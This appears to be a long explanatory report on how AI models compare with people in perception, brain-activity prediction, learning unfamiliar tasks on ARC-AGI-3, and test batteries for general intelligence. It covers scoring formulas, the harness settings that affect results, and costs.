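Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows some of the questions. One is whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. They would fit in the existing gaps, but Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on all three attempts. Another is about the wind direction in a picture of a striped flag against the sky. The wind is blowing towards the camera, but all three models said it was blowing from right to left across the picture.

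The flag fits a wider pattern, reported in *CueClash* (2026), in which frontier models judge three-dimensional relations largely by where things lie in the flat image. The near-perfect score for two-dimensional relations and the weaker one for three dimensions also fit this pattern. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 wrong answers to misperceiving something visible, 41% to a wrong inference about something hidden, and only 5% to errors of logic.

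Video was harder than still images for 23 of the 25 models, by 7.3 points on average. This may be partly because some models did not receive every frame. The clips average about four and a half minutes, and models that could not take a video file directly received at most 500 frames, or fewer than two per second for a clip of that length, so they could miss a glance or a stumble. The gap between people and models is much smaller in other video tests. In Rasheed and colleagues' comparison, people scored 82.6% and the best model scored 75.6%.

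The human scores deserve some suspicion too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* began with 3,466 questions and kept the 522 on which every reviewer agreed, which favours questions people get right. Burnell and colleagues, who treat perception as one of ten parts of general intelligence, recommend testing a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Groups of 3, 16 or 20 people can show that a task is easy, but they are too small to establish what share of adults a model outperforms.

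### Hearing, touch and smell

People can follow one voice in a crowded room, a task that speech recognition software long did poorly. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) played sentences to native speakers of British English and to two families of software. Some sentences had steady background noise with the same mix of frequencies as speech, and others had pub noise. They also varied how loud the noise was and whether the speaker wore a face mask.

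The largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, beat the listeners in every condition except pub noise. The listeners beat all the other systems. Pub noise contains other voices, so a listener has to work out which words belong to the speaker, whereas steady noise only hides part of the signal. These results are two years old, so they set a minimum for what systems in late 2026 can do. They also required a lot of training data. OpenAI trained the first Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, which would take 78 years to play without a break.

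Touch and smell have had far less attention, and the tests of frontier models described here include neither. These models have no skin or nose, so researchers have had to compare people with specialised systems. Fishel and Loeb (2012), in *Bayesian exploration for intelligent identification of textures*, built a robot finger with soft skin, a fluid filling and vibration sensors. After each stroke of a sample, the system selected the next movement that would best distinguish between the remaining candidates. It identified 117 materials with about 95% accuracy and could distinguish some pairs that people could not tell apart by touch. But recognising a fabric is a small part of touch, which people also use to judge how firmly to hold a cup and to notice when it is starting to slip.

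*A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on about 5,000 molecules whose odours experts had already labelled. Fifteen trained people then sniffed 400 new molecules and rated them against a list of words such as "fruity" or "musty". For just over half the molecules, the network's predictions were closer to the group's average than the typical panellist's ratings were. This is an impressive result in chemistry, but the network received each molecule's structure as data and did not have to detect it in the air, and real smells are usually mixtures of many molecules. Whether a general model can match people at touch or smell is an open question.

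### Do models make the same mistakes?

Two observers can have equal scores and still find different things difficult. To measure this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, counted how often two observers were both right or both wrong about the same picture, and corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 80% of the pictures right. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures.

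The networks agreed closely with one another, even when their designs differed, and people agreed with other people, but agreement between people and networks was barely above chance. In the 2021 comparison, models trained on much larger collections made errors somewhat more like people's, but a substantial gap remained even where their scores were as good as people's. The scores did not show this difference, which would matter to anyone relying on the model because a person checking its work would not know where to expect mistakes.

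The newest models also resemble each other more than they resemble people. On questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of those models failed for the same reason. This makes it risky to use one model to check another. If Astra, Gemini and Claude all answer that the books will not fit, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

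A looser standard is whether an answer could pass for a person's. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems. The vision tasks were estimating colours, naming the objects in a scene and predicting where people would look. Human and AI judges decided whether each response came from a person, in 72,191 trials across these and three language tasks. They report that the gap is narrowing, but a model can pass this test without making the human-like errors that κ measures, because it can give plausible answers without ever failing on the pictures that people get wrong.

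### Comparing a model with brain recordings

Behaviour alone cannot show how a brain or a model reaches an answer, so researchers also compare their internal activity. A brain area and a layer of a network have no parts in common that could be matched one to one. The usual solution is to see whether the activity of one predicts the activity of the other:

1. People look at a large set of photographs, or read sentences, in a brain scanner. The scanner records a response from each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue containing a great many neurons.
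2. The researchers run the same items through a model and save the activations, the numbers that its units produce, from one layer.
3. Using part of the items, they find the weights that best turn the activations into a voxel's response. This is a linear map: predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is one unit's activation and each w is its weight.
4. They keep the weights fixed, predict the responses to items left out of step 3, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

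Even a perfect model could not predict a voxel's responses exactly, because they differ a little each time a person sees the same picture. Researchers repeat some pictures to measure how much of the variation in responses is stable, which sets the noise ceiling. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the recordings, they account for 0.5², or 25%, of the variation. If only 40% of the variation is stable, the model explains 25 ÷ 40, or about 63%, of the stable part.

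In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) applied this method to electrode recordings from monkeys. They built their network only to recognise objects, yet its top layer explained about half of the explainable variation in neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral stream. Among the models they compared, those that recognised objects better also tended to predict neural responses better. Many researchers took this as a sign that the demands of the task lead brains and networks towards similar solutions.

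The relationship has weakened as models have improved. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks of different sizes. With more computation, the networks' answers kept becoming more like people's, but their predictions of neural activity stopped getting more accurate. The training images also matter. Raugel and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, varied the size and training of one family of vision models and found that the largest models trained longest on the kinds of scene people see matched the brain most closely.

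In the 2025 Algonauts competition, entrants received brain recordings from four people who had each watched almost 80 hours of video, and had to predict their brain responses to films not included in those recordings. The winning system, Meta's TRIBE, combined a language model, a speech model and the video model V-JEPA2. Its predictions had an average correlation of about 0.215 with the measured responses, compared with about 0.210 for the runner-up. These figures are not adjusted for the noise ceiling, so they understate how much of the predictable response the systems captured.

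### Why very different models predict the brain equally well

Such close results are typical, which makes it hard to use the method to find out which model works like a brain. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 models with brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. Networks with quite different designs and training goals predicted activity in the visual cortex almost equally well when other factors were held constant. Differences in the training pictures had a larger effect.

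Part of the reason is mathematical. If one model's activations are a reversible linear mixture of another's, step 3 can undo the mixing, and an unrestricted linear map gives exactly the same predictions from both. The method tests whether a weighted sum of a model's activations can extract the information. It is largely insensitive to how the model computed that information, and it does not penalize a model for also containing a great deal of information that the brain does not.

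A model can score highly at predicting brain activity for reasons unrelated to perception or meaning. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, found that GPT-2 XL explained nearly all the explainable variation in one set of scans of people reading. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined these data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* The original analysis had split the sentences at random, so sentences from the same passage could be in both the training and the test set. Brain signals recorded close together in time tend to be similar whatever a person is reading. A simple predictor based only on this closeness in time did better than the language models.

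The re-examination also showed that language models with random parameters had done surprisingly well because of the sentences' length and position in the passage. Keeping whole passages together removes the first problem, and any comparison that omits this step is weak evidence of shared processing.

Feather and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the activations that a natural picture or sound produced in one layer of a network, then adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activations in that layer. Later layers therefore respond to the two in almost the same way. If the network discards the same details as people do, people should also recognise the new picture or sound.

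People often could not recognise the pictures and sounds generated to match a network's later layers. A picture that the network classed with a natural photograph could look like meaningless coloured noise, and the same happened with sounds. Changes to the training made the pictures and sounds more recognisable to people, but still less so than to the network. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so part of what each network ignores is specific to that network. The networks that scored best on the standard brain comparisons did not reliably produce pictures that people could recognise. A model can therefore predict brain activity well and still treat as identical two things that no person would confuse.

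## Experiments on learning unfamiliar tasks

Developers can train a model on pictures much like the ones in a vision test, so a high score may only reflect practice. For this reason, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. A program can beat every human at Go and still be unable to play noughts and crosses. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, a foundation he started with Mike Knoop to test this, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

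The studies of children and language models counted everything a learner had heard or read. Chollet's tests instead compare how adults and fully trained models handle problems that are new to both.

### From grid puzzles to games

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's first test, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This takes only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is or what makes a shape symmetrical. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI's models took four years to get from 0% to 5%. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%.

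ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take a person about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 was not told which number stood for which colour, but it correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training. Developers can also use a model to invent similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and then train models on millions of them.

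ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The instructions to a model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only how to reply.

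In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover this, realise that the pattern in the top left corner is the target, and turn the container the right way before each dip. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries, although some easy opening levels do not meet this standard.

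Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" games for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less.

### How the scoring works

ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting moves. The score for one level is

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

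The score is the square of the ratio of human actions to model actions, so if people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. A model that needs twice as many actions as people scores 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that try everything until something works. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

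To save money, ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number of actions. The model in this example would therefore have to stop at 50 actions and would score 0% instead of 1%. The lowest score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, for a total of 15. Suppose a model matches people on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3 and never finishes level 4:

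(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 25%

The overall score is the average across all games. A model that beats people on a level can earn up to 115% for it, which helps offset weaker levels. (The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* report would allow 132%, because it caps the ratio before squaring it.) But a model's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it has finished, so no model can score more than 100% overall.

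### Who the humans were

The human figures come from members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. The technical report lists 486 of them, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 458. Each person had 90 minutes and one attempt at each game, and received $115 to $140 plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

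This is what ARC Prize means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games; it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's results for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did. The private games are harder than the public ones.

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize soon replaced it with the median player's result. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the shortest solution impossible, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, someone who easily beat the baseline on every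 level but one would still score below 100%. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

The median covers only the players who completed the level. In two of the public games, only two people reached the end, so the baseline for the last level comes from those two. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player on every level of every game, which is far more than most people manage. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

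### Below one per cent

In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not beat Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays to find out why the models struggled. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had found the rotating key by its fourth move and the dipping key by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 wasted its moves by playing a game about combining keys as if it were the arcade game Breakout.

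Opus could finish a level while misunderstanding the game. It completed the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 actions on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't prevent it from finishing that level, but the second level required pushing shapes into place. Opus stuck to its theory and never recovered.

### What the harness changed

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, the best result yet. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to ARC Prize's harness, the software that passed the game to the model.

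After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 40 grids, and a single level can take 50 moves. A person playing under these conditions would forget their reasoning after each move and have only a notebook that kept losing its earliest pages.

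OpenAI changed two settings to the ones it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaced old material with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens.

Chollet accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out a harness built for the test but considers general settings fair if any customer can use them and testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both a standard harness and a "provider adapter". The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter uses the company's own tools for managing memory.

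The provider's version is the better comparison with people because the human players kept their memories between moves. The standard harness also tests how well a model selects what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do.

Models score higher with harnesses built for the games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. They reached 99% with two Claude models, after replaying low-scoring games and keeping the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system.

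These results are for the public games, which developers can study in advance. ARC Prize doesn't count such scores, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% by copying human players' moves. In an earlier experiment, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

### GPT-6 Astra and the models since

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory settings, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table adds the results that Faisal reports from ARC Prize's announcement of 4 December:

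| Model (2026) | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2 | – |

Scores with the standard harness also rose from under 1% to 81.2% in about nine months, so memory settings can't explain the whole increase since March.

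With OpenAI's settings, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games, but found that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it approached the games. It invented a shorthand for each one. For instance, "retract10 to2" meant shortening the mechanism of colour 10 to length 2. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing and the fact that it was carrying nothing. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. Astra wrote three programs to find its way through a maze, fight and predict the guards' patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened.

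Comparing moves makes Astra look somewhat better than it is. ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, regardless of how many moves they took, and wasted clicks had almost no consequences for them. Some players restarted levels to find a shorter solution, but others may have pressed keys just to see what happened. The models didn't know how ARC Prize would score them either, but they could reason at length before every move, while the human players had about 20 minutes per game.

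The count of moves also leaves out everything Astra and the players had learned beforehand. The result shows that a trained model can learn a new game from less experience of that game than a person needs, but not that the model needs less experience overall.

### What a game costs

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted. Since people finished only 42% of their attempts at the public games, each finished game cost about $30 plus the $5 bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

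The difference looks much larger if one counts only the energy a player's brain uses:

- 20 watts × 1.5 hours = 0.03 kilowatt-hours per session
- At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, this costs 0.6 cents, or 0.067 cents for each of nine games

Astra's $340 is about 500,000 times as much. But this compares a price with an energy bill, and OpenAI's price also has to cover chips, buildings and staff.

A system from ARC Prize's competition allows a fairer comparison, because entries must run offline on limited hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to run on one graphics card. The system tests theories in short bursts of moves and saves confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours.

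Such a card draws up to 600 watts, so the run took at most about 5.4 kilowatt-hours, not counting the rest of the computer. If the run covered 55 games, people's brains would have used 0.18 kilowatt-hours on the same number of attempts. On these assumptions, the machine used up to 30 times as much energy as the brains, far less than 500,000 times as much.

With the standard harness, Astra cost $26,098 to run at its highest reasoning setting and $48,090 at its medium setting, which scored much lower. The highest setting presumably cost less because Astra understood the games sooner and wasted fewer moves. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% on the low setting, possibly because without private reasoning it did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. With OpenAI's memory settings, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning.

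### How far to trust the scores

The squared penalty and the strict baseline made the early models look further behind people than they were. In July, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games against a human baseline of 100%, but OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored about 48%. Models that scored below 1% had still finished almost no levels, so the scoring did not create the gap. The scoring matters little for Astra's best result of 99.9%, because only a player that finishes almost every level efficiently can score that high.

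The choice of games is a bigger limitation. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and a designer has made sure there is a goal and a way to reach it. Someone learning to cook or to manage a team has none of these guarantees.

The games also require very little perception. A person looks at coloured squares, but a model receives the grid as text that gives the exact contents of every cell. This may be why Astra can master these games but answer only about half the questions in Guo and colleagues' tests on what a picture or video implies.

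Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and suggests adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, who also can't explain their answers.

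Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out the right answers with his hoof, but he was reacting to small movements that his questioners made without noticing. He failed when they didn't know the answer. People had wrongly taken his correct answers as evidence that he could do arithmetic.

Earlier ARC results show that this can happen with machines. Opus won a level with a false theory. In 2026, a model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, though it had only 76 million parameters and few people would call a model that small generally intelligent.

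Astra is less likely to have used a similar trick, because it had to apply what it learned to increasingly difficult levels of games that ARC Prize had kept private, and its notes describe rules that worked. But its scores don't rule out that it trained on many similar games. Testers could adapt Mitchell's proposal by changing one rule after a model has learned a game and checking whether the model revises only the part of its plan that depends on that rule.

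### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but did not join those who declared after the model's release that AGI had arrived. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are narrow in scope and format, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

This position is consistent with Chollet's defense of the test in March, when he argued that a true AGI would eventually solve the games because ordinary people can. That makes success a requirement for AGI but not proof of it, because ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a person can learn, and the games involve only a small sample of those skills.

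The results do undermine some of ARC Prize's earlier claims. When it published its human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Given Astra's scores, the dataset is no longer evidence for that claim. The technical report also argued in April that models could reason well only in areas they already knew a lot about. Five months later Astra was working out unfamiliar games from scratch, although this doesn't show how it would do outside games.

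ARC Prize describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will include tasks that require genuinely new ideas. The human baseline may be harder to set than for earlier versions, since most people rarely have such ideas.

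## Test batteries for the whole range of human abilities

ARC-AGI-3 tests one ability, learning an unfamiliar game, in great detail. A test battery covers many abilities in less detail, so its designers first have to decide which abilities make up human intelligence. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century by examining which test scores correlate.

### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

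People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but some scores are more closely related than others. A person's score for rotating shapes in the mind, for example, predicts their score for folding imaginary paper better than it predicts their vocabulary. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying abilities, or factors, that would produce such a pattern. If a single factor explained everything, the correlation between two tests would be

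r = λ₁ × λ₂

where each λ is one test's correlation with the factor. Suppose λ is 0.7 for rotating shapes and 0.6 for folding paper. The two scores should then have a correlation of 0.42. If the real correlation is 0.6, the tests must have something else in common, and psychologists add another factor for it, such as visual processing.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, or CHC, combines the results of many such analyses into three levels. The top level is a general factor called *g*, the second is broad abilities such as memory and visual processing, and the third is dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated items. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used CHC to design a battery for AI. They write in *A Definition of AGI* that almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time have moved towards this structure since the late 1990s.

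### Ten abilities worth 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide intelligence into ten abilities and give each 10 points out of 100. The battery describes tasks, with examples, rather than providing a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model on these tasks using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may arrive at different totals.

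| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

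GPT-5 scored 58% in the first version of the paper. Of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4, 12 come from vision, hearing and working memory for things other than text, because GPT-4 as tested could not process images or sound. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models, and both are now far behind the best current models.

### Where GPT-5 lost points

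Vision is worth ten points: four for perceiving images and video, three for producing them, two for reasoning about them and one for scanning them. GPT-5 got two points for perception, two for producing images, and none for reasoning or scanning. The reasoning tasks include working out which flat patterns fold into a cube and which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. The scanning tasks include finding the way through a maze.

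In hearing, GPT-5 got all four points for transcribing speech. It got two out of three for speaking, which requires a natural-sounding voice and conversation without long delays or interruptions. It got none for phonetics, rhythm or musical judgment. Typical tasks in these areas include saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, repeating a rhythm and picking the higher of two notes.

Ten tests measure speed, each worth one point. Both models got full marks for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and no points for the other seven, which include reaction time, comparing images or sounds, and moving a mouse pointer. Both therefore scored 30% for speed, even though a model can write much faster than any typist. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that GPT-5 was slow at anything involving images or sound.

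"A Definition of AGI" treats GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories as the most worrying result. The storage tasks are ones an assistant or a colleague does every day, such as recalling the name of someone they met yesterday, the ending of a draft novel they read the day before or the new spreadsheet format the office agreed on this week. The retrieval tasks cover what the model learned in training. GPT-5 got four points out of six for quickly coming up with words and ideas, but none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. One example question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

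Some of these zeros are probably out of date. GPT-5 got no points for working out an unstated rule from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra did this repeatedly in ARC-AGI-3. Kimi K3's score of 85.7% on puzzles that include mazes and tangled lines suggests a current model would get some points for scanning too.

Memory is harder to regrade. Many systems now save notes in files and can look up earlier conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because a long prompt or a search tool makes up for a missing ability and hides the gap. They suggest that a real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it gains experience. But their tasks only test whether the system remembers, so a grader who accepted the notes could award up to ten more points without any change to the model.

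### What an average hides

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to giving every ability the same weight. A system that scores 90% for speed and 0% for storing memories gets nine points towards AGI, although it forgets everything between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that even a system with a total of 90% would have a kind of amnesia if it scored zero for storage, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

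Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores, called a generalised mean:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Each *s* is one ability's score, and *p* sets how much a strong ability can make up for a weak one. At *p* = 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. For a system with two abilities, scored 90% and 10%, these three means are 50%, 30% and 18%. Fourati's coherence score is the average of Mₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

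The first two rows of the table are Fourati's results, which use GPT-5's earlier total of 58%. The last two rows come from the same formula with one change each.

| | *p* = 1 (%) | *p* = 0.5 (%) | *p* = 0 (%) | *p* = −0.5 (%) | *p* = −1 (%) | Coherence score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| GPT-5 with 30% for storing memories | 61 | 58 | 55 | 53 | 50 | 55 |
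| GPT-5 with zeros counted as 1% | 58 | 52 | 39 | 21 | 9 | 36 |

Fourati also considers raising memory storage from 0% to 30%, which adds only three points to the ordinary average but more than doubles the coherence score. This fits the intuition that a system's skill in mathematics cannot make up for a lack of lasting memory.

However, the exact figure of 24% means very little. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with 0.000001. Counting each zero as 1% instead raises GPT-5's coherence score to 36%, as the last row of the table shows, although Fourati describes 0.000001 as too small to affect the results. No test can distinguish an ability of 1% from one of 0.0001%.

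The same problem is worse within a single ability. When Fourati recalculates GPT-5's hearing score with a weighted geometric mean, the score falls from 60% to 1.4%, even though the model got full marks for transcribing speech. By this method, a person who could not keep a beat but had perfect scores on every other part of hearing would get 25% for hearing instead of 90%.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18% depending on the version. This is probably a coincidence. The winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, but that is no reason to think the winning system hears or remembers better than GPT-5.

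### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026 doesn't calculate a total score, so it doesn't have to decide how much weight to give each ability. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (which include planning and switching between approaches). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these.

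The list differs from the CHC battery in ways that would change a robot's or a chatbot's results. It includes controlling a body under generation, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills. Burnell and colleagues don't list speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it on every task.

Perception has the following parts:

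| | Basic features | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Brightness, edges, colour, depth, motion, shape | Recognising, locating and counting objects; understanding images and video; picking out words; reading |
| Hearing | Loudness, pitch, rhythm; separating sounds and finding their direction; splitting speech into words | Understanding speech; recognising speakers and other sounds; following events by ear |
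| Text | Telling symbols apart; splitting text into words | Understanding language and computer code |

A system should also be able to combine information from its senses, and testers should measure this for every combination. The detailed list leaves out touch, smell and temperature. Burnell and colleagues think these senses would be useful for cooking or manufacturing, but do not know how much they matter for intelligence. The list includes text, although people have no separate sense for it. At a minimum, a model should understand a text as well as a person who reads it on a page.

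The testing has three stages:

1. The system does a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The questions must be private, so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent organisation checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms.

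A system that scores below the median on any of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone.

The middle standard is hard to meet because it requires an above-median score on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would manage this. The real share would be larger because human abilities tend to go together. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, it would be one person in 11. An AI that passed would therefore be more evenly capable than most adults. The CHC battery is stricter still. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability tested, not a typical college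 graduate.

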